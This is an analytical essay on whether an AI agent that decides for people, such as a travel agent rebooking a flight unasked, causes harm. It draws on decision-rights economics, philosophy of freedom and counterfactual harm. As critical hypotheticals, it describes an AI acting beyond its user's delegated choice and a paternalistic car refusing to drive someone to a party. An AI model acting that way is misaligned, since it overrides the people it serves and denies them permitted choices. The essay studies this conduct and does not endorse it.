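# Loss of human control over decisions delegated to AI: when automation overrides human choice and what counts as a harm

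## Handing decisions to AI: who decides, who is affected, and what harm means

Delegation means letting another person or a system make a decision that one could have made oneself. People have always delegated to other people. A patient, for example, leaves the choice of drug to a doctor, and a company leaves the choice of supplier to a buyer. Automation extended delegation to machines. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. AI has widened the range of such jobs to include decisions that depend on judgement or taste, such as whom to interview for a post. AI agents can also carry out what they decide, because they take actions towards a goal, such as booking, paying or sending, as well as giving answers. People are glad to give up some of these decisions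 and would rather keep others, and there is dispute about when losing one is a harm.

In a small example of the problem, an airline cancels a flight, and the traveller's AI agent, which has access to their email, calendar and payment card, books a seat on a later flight without asking. The traveller would have taken a train. The example does not specify whether the flight is faster or cheaper than the train, or what the traveller told the agent when setting it up.

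### Formal and real authority

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. Economists come to the idea through contracts, which cannot cover every eventuality, so someone must have the authority to decide what they leave open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines decision rights as the authority to decide in circumstances the contract does not cover. It argues that instructions to an AI system are incomplete in much the same way, because designers cannot foresee every situation in which the system will act. The traveller's settings may well have contained nothing about trains, leaving the agent to fill the gap.

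Someone can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They point to large companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions below them propose.

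Their model shows how the two come apart. A boss and a subordinate can carry out one project or none, out of several that look identical until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his recommendation, since choosing blind could land her with something much worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

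$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where *g<sub>P</sub>(E)* is the cost to her of investigating. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The subordinate's choice then prevails 72% of the time, although the boss has the right to reverse every one of his choices.

The same formula shows how much the boss gains by looking into things herself. Ignoring the effort involved, a small rise in *E* gains her *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit. That is 0.75*B* with a subordinate who is often ignorant and often at odds with her (*e* and *α* both 0.5), but only 0.19*B* with one who is well informed and like-minded (both 0.9). The boss therefore has the least reason to check on a good subordinate, and real authority shifts to him without anyone deciding that it should. It would shift to an AI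 agent in the same way, simply because the agent was good at its job. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, and a traveller stranded at a departure gate is likely to be short of both attention and time.

The subordinate in the model has private reasons to prefer one project over another, such as perks or an easier life, and he puts in less effort when he expects the boss to overrule him. An AI agent draws no salary and has no career. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute its conflict of interest instead to the goal that designers specify, which never quite matches what people value. Human effort still matters where a person could do the job. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who must give authority either to a person or to an AI whose choices are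 closer to her own. If she wants the person to keep learning about the options, she is more likely to leave the decision with the person, and she invests less in making the AI reliable.

Real authority can also shift before anyone makes a choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an analysis of AI decision support in organisations, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to systems that list the options and frame the trade-offs between them. Such a system can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the travel agent had shown three flights and no train, the traveller could have chosen freely among the flights, but the software would already have settled whether to fly or take the train, the only point the traveller cared about.

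### From advice to action that nobody can stop

Organisations give AI systems authority over particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) explains that an organisation can permit a system to recommend something without permitting it to approve, execute or stop it. Engineers have long graded these permissions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Four levels are enough for most purposes in this report.

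| Step | What the agent does about the cancelled flight | What the traveller still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lists ways to travel, or recommends one | The choice and the booking, though not what makes the list |
| Action after approval | Picks a flight and waits for a yes | A veto; without an answer, nothing happens |
| Action unless stopped | Announces that it will book in ten minutes | A veto, if the traveller sees the message in time |
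| Action that cannot be stopped | Books, and perhaps reports it afterwards | Nothing about the booking itself; at most, repairs later |

The largest change comes between waiting for a yes and waiting for a no, because the default flips. A traveller who is asleep keeps their options in the one case and has a plane ticket in the other. Sheridan and Verplank gave this veto window a level of its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, whose five-level scale ARC adopts, have no such level. They grade agents by the role left to the user:

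- An operator makes the plan and directs the work, while the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
- A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over or edit the output directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential step.
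- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Even at the top of this scale, the observer can switch the agent off, but doing so stops everything the agent is doing. The observer cannot change one decision while letting the rest run, and this is the sense in which the agent "cannot be stopped". A traveller who switches the agent off an hour after the booking still has the seat and no train ticket, because switching it off does not undo the booking.

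The difference between the consultant and approver levels matters a great deal in the rebooking case. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a research report. At the approver level, the agent has already chosen a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas at the consultant level it may ask what the user needs from the report. The travel equivalents would be "Shall I book the 18:40?" and "How do you want to get there?", and only the second question is likely to bring up the train. An approver-level agent also has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, and many people would call a replacement flight routine. Feng and colleagues count recognising consequential actions among the unsolved problems.

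They also argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a crude one run unattended. If they are right, technical progress alone cannot explain why the travel agent did not ask, because somebody designed or configured it to go ahead.

### Who loses the decision

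The steps describe how much control remains, but not how the decision passed from a person to AI or whether that person ever controlled it. There are four situations to distinguish, each illustrated with an invented example.

A man who is tired of planning dinners lets an app choose the week's groceries. He hands over the decision willingly and can take it back next week.

When a supermarket chain moves the staff rota from its store managers to scheduling software, it imposes automation on the people who used to decide, as a state could also do. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. The chain always had formal authority over rotas, but the managers had real authority because they knew who had a sick child and who could not work with whom. The managers lost that real authority to the software, while the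 chain kept its formal authority. This makes their grievance harder to state, since the chain can truthfully reply that they never had the right to decide.

A driver edges towards the lane marking to give a cyclist more room, and the car's lane-keeping system pulls the wheel back. This is an override, because the system replaces the driver's decision with its own while the driver is making it. People can also override machines, and many safeguards for automated decisions rely on their being able to do so.

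When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant is a person decided about, someone who is affected by a decision but was never the one to make it. The applicant may have many complaints, such as a mistake in the data or the lack of any explanation, but cannot complain of having lost the decision. The loan officer who used to make these decisions can, and is in much the same position as the store managers. An argument that works for the applicant may therefore fail for the loan officer, and vice versa.

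The rebooking falls between the grocery app and the lane-keeping system. The traveller chose to use the agent but may not have meant to let it choose between plane and train. The agent acted before the traveller had decided, so it did not reverse the traveller's choice.

### Harm and wrong

Philosophers of law use "harm" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who apply it to almost anything regrettable. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Joel Feinberg starts from what he calls the orthodox analysis, which says that to harm people is to invade their interests, meaning to block something in which they have a stake. Some interests are in things anyone needs for any purpose, like health and enough money. Others rest on a person's own long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book.

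Wanting something, even badly, does not by itself give a person a stake in it. In Feinberg's example, a football fan with no money on the match may long for a win, but a defeat does not affect their interests. A passing wish to go to the cinema does not create a stake either. By this standard, a traveller who merely fancied taking the train is disappointed but not harmed. A traveller who gave up flying years ago on principle, and has arranged their life around that, does have a stake, and so perhaps does one who needed the quiet hours on the train to finish a piece of work.

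Feinberg adds that only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake that does enormous harm in the everyday sense does none in the usual legal sense. He was not writing about software, but if an AI agent can't invade an interest either, a legal complaint about what it does has to be directed at whoever built it, sold it or set it up.

A wrong is a breach of what others owe a person. Harms and wrongs often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A new bakery that wins customers with better bread sets back the old bakery's interests but wrongs nobody. A lodger who reads the landlord's diary and puts it back has wronged the landlord, but may not have set back any of the landlord's interests. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) counts a setback as a harm, for the purposes of criminal law, only if it is also a wrong.

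Feinberg's own work suggests one thing that the agent, or its maker, might have owed the traveller. In a passage that the philosopher Richard Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg holds that a person's life belongs to that person. Where the interests of others are not directly involved, "he must be the one to decide—for better or worse". The last four words matter most here because they allow for a decision that the person would have made badly.

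Harms and wrongs are hard to distinguish when a person loses the power to make a decision. If running their own affairs is one of the person's long-range aims, taking the decision away directly sets back an interest, so the loss is a harm whatever else happens. If people value deciding only because they usually know best what suits them, the loss is at most a wrong unless it leads to something worse.

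### Loss of autonomy in lists of AI harms

Researchers who catalogue the harms of AI have often listed the loss of decisions separately. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) drew on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to identify nine types of harm, including physical, psychological, financial and "autonomy" harms. Autonomy harms are losses of or limits on "the ability or rights of an individual, group or entity to make decisions", or on control over their identity or output. They include identity theft and breach of copyright. The traveller's case fits a narrower entry, "autonomy/agency loss", which is the loss of an "ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals".

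This is far from settled. When Abercrombie and colleagues compared their list with eight others, only three of the eight included autonomy, while six included physical harm. Their general definition of harm also fits the traveller poorly, because it refers to damage to "third-parties" and the traveller is the user of the system.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has a wider base, with more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). One subdomain, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers both "humans delegating key decisions to AI systems" and "AI systems making decisions that diminish human control and autonomy". It therefore includes both the willing user of a grocery app and the driver whose car steers against them. The possible results it lists are that people feel disempowered,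 lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally weaker. The wording allows the lost decision to be read either as the harm itself or as a cause of later harms. Version 4, the newest release, added nine frameworks and about 200 categories of risk in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

Other lists use similar names for different things. IBM's *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* warns of agents shifting decisions, thinking and control from people to machines, which describes the rebooking well. *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables*, from the US policy group SCSP, reserves "loss of autonomy" for systems that lead users to have involuntary thoughts or feelings, or to act out of character or against their will. That definition doesn't fit the traveller, whose problem was that they did nothing at all. A list entry shows that its compilers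 took a loss seriously enough to name it, but it is not an argument that the loss is bad when everything else goes well.

That argument has three main positions, which disagree about whether the agent harmed the traveller. The first is that losing the choice is bad in itself, so the agent harmed the traveller even if the flight was the better option. The second, the comparative account of harm, holds that an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the answer depends on how the flight compares with the train. The third is that harm depends on what the traveller agreed to, so the same booking could be a service to someone who had told the agent to handle any disruption and an intrusion on someone who had asked it only to watch for delays.

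## The view that taking away a choice is wrong even when the result is good

Suppose that, after the cancellation, the AI travel agent books the 10:15 train without asking, and the traveller would have chosen the same train, seat and fare. Anyone who thinks the traveller has still lost something must explain what it is.

Standard economic theory does not count losing options as a loss if the person keeps the one they would have picked. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes how economists value a budget set, meaning every combination of goods a consumer can afford, by the one combination the consumer picks. If all the others vanished, they would judge the consumer to be exactly as well off as before. Sen objects that this confuses how much freedom someone has with how much that freedom does for their well-being. A person might be no worse off with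 one option than with ten, but it doesn't follow that they are equally free.

### Doing under orders what one would have done anyway

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) imagines a man called Kim who decides to spend Sunday at home. In scenario A, he does. In scenario B, thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter. In scenario C, they order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him severely if he leaves. Kim spends the day at home in both A and C, but in C he could not safely have done anything else.

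Sen uses the example to separate two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is a person's ability to achieve what they value, however that comes about. The process aspect is whether they make the choice themselves, without others forcing it on them. Scenario B damages both, and scenario C clearly damages the process aspect.

Whether C also damages Kim's opportunities depends on how one describes the outcome. A and C are identical if only where he ends up counts (Sen's "culmination outcome"), but C is worse if how he got there counts too (the "comprehensive outcome"). In C, Kim can't go for a walk or change his mind at noon, and he can no longer stay at home by choice. Sen prefers the broader description, while granting that C limits Kim's opportunities much less than B does. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen reverses the example. Authoritarian bosses order a woman called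 Natasha to go out for the evening, which she would have done anyway, and Sen again finds that this violates her freedom.

The traveller with the right train ticket seems to be in much the same position as Kim in scenario C. The traveller has lost nothing on the narrow description, but on the broad one has lost the chance to look through the timetable or to decide on a whim to stay another night. A refundable ticket would restore most of that.

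An important difference is that the thugs would have stopped Kim if he had wanted to go out, whereas an agent that predicted the traveller's wishes perfectly would have booked a flight if the traveller had wanted one. The traveller's preferences still determine the outcome, and the traveller loses only the act of choosing. An agent that always books the cheapest ticket, and happens to match the traveller's wishes this time, is closer to the thugs. The traveller also set up the agent, whereas Kim never invited the thugs in. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that harm depends on what a person agreed to.

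### Counting the options

If unchosen options matter, it would help to know how much freedom a traveller loses when three options become one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, took up the general version of this problem. They proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only fly is exactly as free as someone who can only take the train.
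2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each sounds reasonable, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that together they leave only one possible ranking, which is to count the options. For any two sets *A* and *B*,

$$A \text{ offers at least as much freedom as } B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

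where the bars stand for the number of options in the set.

Suppose the traveller's options are flight, train and coach. {flight, train} offers more freedom than {train} by the second axiom. Adding the coach to both sets preserves that ranking by the third axiom, so {flight, train, coach} offers more than {train, coach}. {train, coach} in turn offers more than {train} by the second axiom, so going from three options to one takes the traveller two steps down. Under the first axiom, it makes no difference which option is left, so an agent that leaves only the train the traveller wanted removes exactly as much freedom as one that leaves only a flight they would hate.

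That result partly suits people who hold this view, because it separates the loss of choice from the quality of the result. But it also has absurd consequences, such as that three overnight coaches with long waits in the cold would offer as much freedom as a flight, a train and a hire car. Sen had argued in *Freedom of Choice* that nobody can measure freedom without judging how good the options are, which counting doesn't do. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting rule "naive". Their theorem is probably most useful as a warning that at least one of the three axioms must be rejected, and the first is the obvious candidate.

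Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, values unchosen options, though not all equally, by comparing sets of options across the preferences a person might turn out to have. Suppose the traveller may wake up in a hurry, in which case the flight is best, or with work to finish, in which case the train is. Having both options is then better than having only one, but a coach that is never the best option adds nothing. If the traveller's preferences are certain, the unchosen options lose their value, as in the standard economic answer. This approach explains why it helps to keep options open when an agent might guess wrong, but not what is missing when the agent never guesses wrong.

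The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 against the idea that more options are better. Comparing options takes time and effort, and people who can choose become answerable for what they choose, or for failing to choose at all. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, add that a very large number of options can produce anxiety instead of satisfaction. They conclude that nobody can coherently defend freedom as good in itself, and they defend the weaker claim that a shortfall in freedom is bad unless something else outweighs it.

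I think the weaker claim is enough here, and Dworkin's point undermines it less than it first seems to. He is concerned with how many options a person should have, not with who chooses among them. A traveller who would much rather see two trains than forty can still mind when somebody else picks the train. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) cites Dworkin and notes that people also place different values on "having the choice whether to have the choice". An agent that asks "Shall I deal with this?" leaves that choice with the traveller without making them read the timetable.

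### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even when nobody orders them to do anything. Rubel and colleagues explain his idea with the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. Pettit's account defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another person's unchecked power, whether or not that person uses it. For someone to be free, Pettit requires interference to be "absent over variations in how far others are hostile or friendly".

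Wealth does not protect people from this kind of unfreedom. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's company controlled a sizeable share of Russia's oil, and he could do almost anything he liked until he fell out with the government, which imprisoned him for nearly a decade.

Suppose a car's software can overrule the driver at any moment. Its maker is benevolent and has set it to step in only when the driver would be grateful, and it has never yet done so. By Pettit's standard, the driver still drives by the maker's permission. A longer clean record would not change this, because the record only shows how the maker has behaved while friendly. The maker could rewrite the software overnight or sell the company to someone less scrupulous. A limit on the power itself would help, such as an off-switch that the driver controls or a rule that the maker cannot change alone.

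The software itself probably does not dominate anyone, for much the same reason that Feinberg's earthquake cannot invade an interest. The company that can rewrite the software is a better candidate. This also means that Sen's and Pettit's concerns can arise separately. The driver makes every decision and has nothing like Kim's complaint, but is still subject to someone's unchecked power. The traveller whose agent books the right train has lost a choice, but is subject to little domination if they can cap what the agent spends and dismiss it whenever they like.

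### The happy slave argument

Krook (2025) holds in *When Autonomy Breaks* that the loss of autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He starts with slaveholders and their allies in the American South, who defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook expects modern readers to reject this defence. He then imagines an AI far more intelligent than people, which acts entirely in their interests and decides what they eat, whom they date and what work they do. He argues that if happiness could not justify slavery, it cannot justify this arrangement either.

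Krook rejects the slaveholders' defence mostly by denying that the happiness was real. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass was right, but because the result was terrible, slavery can't show that losing a choice is bad even when the result is good. To show that, Krook needs to claim that slavery would be wrong even if an enslaved person really were content. Most people would accept this too, and on Pettit's account slavery would still be wrong because the owner could do as he pleased with the person, however kind he was.

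It is much less clear that the argument applies to decisions people can take back. An enslaved person could not leave, and the owner had power over every part of their life. Someone who lets an app choose their groceries can delete it at any time, and the app controls nothing else. They could use it and still consistently believe that slavery is wrong even when the enslaved person is happy.

Krook's second, closer comparison is to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions in a person's best interests. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her daily schedule and whether she could marry, while she was performing on world tours. She had to go before a judge to end it. Krook argues that such control is disempowering even when each decision serves the person's interests.

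Her case suggests that the slavery argument is strong when someone needs another's permission to get a decision back, and very weak when they can simply start deciding again. Krook would reply that the second situation can turn into the first, because people who stop making decisions lose the skill. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what happens after many handovers, and the slavery comparison is not evidence for it.

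### What a perfect predictor leaves out

Scanlon starts with the more ordinary question of why anyone would want what happens to depend on their choice. He gives three kinds of reason, and a perfect predictor affects each differently.

The first reason to value choice is that people often know what they will like. Choosing from a menu, for example, is a good way to get a dinner one enjoys. Scanlon calls this the predictive value of choice, and it depends on the chooser's condition and the available alternatives. In an exotic restaurant, Scanlon might do better if a knowledgeable friend ordered for him. If something could predict perfectly what he would like, this reason for choosing would disappear. For a tired traveller at a departure gate, predictive value might even be a reason to hand over the choice.

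Choices also express the person who makes them, and Scanlon calls this demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to enjoy one she had chosen, because the present is supposed to show that he remembered what she likes and gave up time to find it. He wants to furnish his own flat for similar reasons, even if a decorator would do it better. If an AI ordered exactly the scarf he would have bought, the result would be the same, and the scarf would still reflect his taste, since the software presumably learned it from him. But the present would lose some of its value because it would no longer show that he had gone looking for it.

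The third reason is that losing a choice can lower a person's standing. When people normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent, taking the decision away from someone suggests that they fall short. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and risk ordering badly, to avoid revealing his ignorance of foreign food. Whether choosing would keep this symbolic value if an AI could perfectly predict what people want depends on who has to use the AI. If a city required only benefit claimants to hand their household budgets to an AI, the requirement would still be insulting, however well the AI managed their money. If nearly everyone used one, people would no longer be expected to manage their own budgets, so using it wouldn't mark claimants as less competent.

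Scanlon also describes cases in which people would rather not choose. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer that the outcome did not depend on him, so that nobody could read it as a judgement of merit or loyalty. His account therefore sometimes favours handing the decision to someone or something else.

### Thermostats, autopilots and the drive to a party

Critics may suspect that this view condemns too much. A thermostat turns the boiler on and an autopilot adjusts a plane's controls, and hardly anybody feels wronged by losing those choices. According to Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related complaint about Sen, accusing him of an "athletic" picture of the person, in which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what it contains.

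One reply is that a thermostat carries out a person's choice. Someone sets it to 19 degrees, and the boiler fires to maintain that temperature. The autopilot likewise holds the course the pilot selected. A thermostat that replaced the chosen temperature with one it calculated to be healthier would override that choice. Defenders can therefore object to losing control over the setting without objecting to the machine that maintains it. In *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, Bhorat (2023) similarly argues for a right that protects people's ability to work, to know where the content they consume comes from and to make their own decisions. He says explicitly that this right does not require dismantling modern technology.

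Some devices do overrule people, and for these Scanlon's account of paternalism is more useful. He thinks that a law restricting people for their own good is likely to seem justified when four things are true:

- People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
- In the circumstances, choosing for themselves is a poor way to avoid it.
- The choice expresses very little about them.
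- Most people are prone to the same mistake, so the law singles nobody out as inferior.

His own example is the seat belt. He regards the lost choice as trivial but accepts that other people mind it a great deal. Automatic emergency braking also passes. A crash is serious, the driver has no time to think, choosing when to brake is rarely a form of self-expression, and everyone is prone to slow reactions.

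Krook's example of a self-driving car shows the limit of this permission. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and he accepts that such figures are a serious reason to let the car drive. He then imagines a car that will do anything to prevent harm, and so refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. The car is still trying to prevent a crash, but turning up for a friend reveals a lot about a person, and people can judge for themselves whether a party is worth a wet drive. A reason to let the car brake therefore doesn't justify letting it decide whether you go out.

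The thermostat reply creates a problem for defenders of this view. If a device is harmless whenever it carries out an earlier choice, the travel agent might be harmless too, since the traveller chose to switch it on. Whether the agent was carrying out the traveller's choice depends on whether "rebook me if anything goes wrong" covers swapping a plane for a train, and defenders can't settle that by appealing only to the value of choice.

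### Decisions that people owe to others

The bank's loan applicant never had a decision to lose, so none of Sen's or Scanlon's examples quite fits. According to Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, some people in that position can complain instead that another human being owed them a decision and did not make it.

Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to particular people. She argues that even if an AI reached the same conclusions as human experts, a defendant facing life in prison would still deserve a judge who understands what the sentence will do to the defendant's life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. In her view, an AI cannot give this respect because it lacks self-consciousness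 and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the AI's answer does not give it either.

She also argues, following the philosopher John Dewey, that citizens live up to their dignity partly by taking "effective responsibility" for their society. If software inferred what they wanted from their data and acted on it, they might come to feel that shaping society was no longer their job. Judges who have to apply a law to the person in front of them are also more likely to keep asking whether the law is a good one, while a system that perfectly matched the sentences judges give today would reproduce the unjust ones too.

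I find the argument about the defendant persuasive, but it does not fully support a right to a human decision. A magistrate who rushes through forty cases in a morning may not bear the weight of any of them, so having a human decide is not enough. Because Susienka assumes equal results, she does not say how many extra mistakes a defendant should risk to have a human judge. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would let people choose an AI judge, for instance if courts had repeatedly treated them with bias.

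### Which decisions matter most

People who hold this view object to losing some choices more than others, and they disagree about which losses are wrong because they have different reasons for holding it. Scanlon thinks it very important that people choose what they wear and whom they live with. He cares more about choosing his career and way of life than about choosing his furniture, because those choices express more of him and because losing them would imply that he could not run his own life. He treats such rankings as a rough starting point for moral argument, since some people would rank things differently. Experiments on the control premium, the expected value that people give up to decide for themselves, are one way to see how much people differ.

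Susienka expects liberty, health and relationships to need the most protection, since people are most vulnerable in those areas, but wants the public to settle the list by debate. Krook is most worried about decisions that shape the direction of a person's life, such as what to believe, whom to love and what work to do. Under Pettit's idea of non-domination, which does not produce a list of topics, a minor decision can matter if it is one of many that someone else could take over at will.

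These priorities can conflict. A prison sentence ranks near the top of Susienka's list, although nobody thinks defendants should choose their own sentences as a form of self-expression. An anniversary present matters a good deal to Scanlon but would matter little to Susienka. The traveller's train ranks low on most of these lists, but it would rank higher for someone who had given up flying on principle. Taking the slower train is how that person lives by the principle. If an agent books it unasked, they still avoid the flight but never get the chance to turn it down.

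## The view that there is no harm without a worse result

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the comparative account of harm as follows. An event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning a world otherwise as much like the real one as possible. On this account, a traveller whose AI agent books the right train without asking has suffered no harm.

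The account is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to weigh the value of choosing. Using a thermostat needs no special justification, because a warm house makes nobody worse off. The bank's loan applicant, who never had a decision to lose, can apply the account as easily as the loan officer who did, since each only has to ask whether they ended up worse off.

### Putting numbers on the rebooking

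Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula that an AI system could use. Without the probabilities, it is

$$\text{harm} = \max\{0,\; V_{\text{otherwise}} - V_{\text{actual}}\}$$

where *V*<sub>actual</sub> is the value to the person of what happened and *V*<sub>otherwise</sub> is the value of what would have happened instead. Harm is never negative, because any improvement counts separately as a benefit.

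Suppose the train is worth 65 to the traveller, counting price, comfort and arrival time, and the flight is worth 70. Left alone, the traveller would have taken the train. Since 65 − 70 is negative, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 5. If the flight had been worth 50, the harm would have been 15. The fact that nobody asked the traveller does not affect either result.

An agent has to book before it knows how the journey will go, so it needs the probabilities. Suppose the flight is equally likely to leave on time, when it is worth 90, or late, when it is worth 50. It is still worth 70 on average, but compared with the default action, the traveller gains 25 half the time and loses 15 half the time. The expected benefit is 12.5 and the expected harm is 7.5, a difference of 5 points, as before. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected value over the default action always equals expected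 benefit minus expected harm.

An agent that maximises expected value will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting *λ* times the harm from the value of an action, where *λ* measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. With *λ* at 1, the uncertain flight scores 70 − 7.5 = 62.5, less than the train's 65, so the agent does not change the traveller's plans.

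They support this with an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first treatment because the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of the total. A system can therefore match or beat the alternative on average and still harm particular people.

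### What would otherwise have happened

The figure of 65 assumes that the traveller would have caught the train, but they might have delayed until it sold out and spent the night at the airport. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that most ordinary cases of harm are like this, in that it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that they would not have been. Averaging over the possibilities gives a usable estimate of *V*<sub>otherwise</sub>, but that estimate does not make it true or false that this traveller ended up worse off.

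People also disagree about which alternative is the baseline. If the alternative is having no agent, the traveller gets the train and the flight does no harm. If it is an agent that asks first, and asking would have led to a morning flight worth 80, the harm is 10. The agent's maker will prefer the first comparison and the traveller the second. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes considering only alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. That helps if everyone agrees on the question. The train is relevant to "How do I get there?" but not to "Which flight do I take?"

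With three options, comparing them in pairs can lead round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis who can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak ones:

| Treatment | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover, with side effects; 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs |
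| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects; 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs |

Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. They move from no treatment to the strong drugs, since at least half of patients gain, and then from the strong drugs to the weak ones for the same reason. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with the weak drugs.

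The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average values, which cannot produce a circle. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a full recovery without side effects, all three treatments average 3.5. An agent choosing among a flight, a train and a coach could produce the same kind of circle if it counted only how many travellers it disappointed.

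Pre-emption is a different problem, in which a second cause would have produced the same loss anyway. In the standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Similarly, if a travel agent cancels a non-refundable hotel room one minute before the hotel's own software would have done so, the traveller loses the room, but on the comparative account the agent did no harm.

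The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman has merely failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts such cases among the most serious challenges to the account. They matter for AI agents because an agent could always have done more for its user. An agent that overlooks a free upgrade has hardly harmed its user, unless the user was paying it to find upgrades.

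### A default value and a better test for causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to fix both problems. They describe a situation with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations showing how each depends on the others. Every outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default value, *d*, to which they compare the actual outcome. An event harms a person if two conditions hold, and strictly harms them if a third holds as well:

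1. The actual outcome is worth less than *d*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The second condition uses a more flexible test for causes than asking what would have happened without the event, because it allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the event changes. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the cannonball still does not kill him but the heart attack never happens, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

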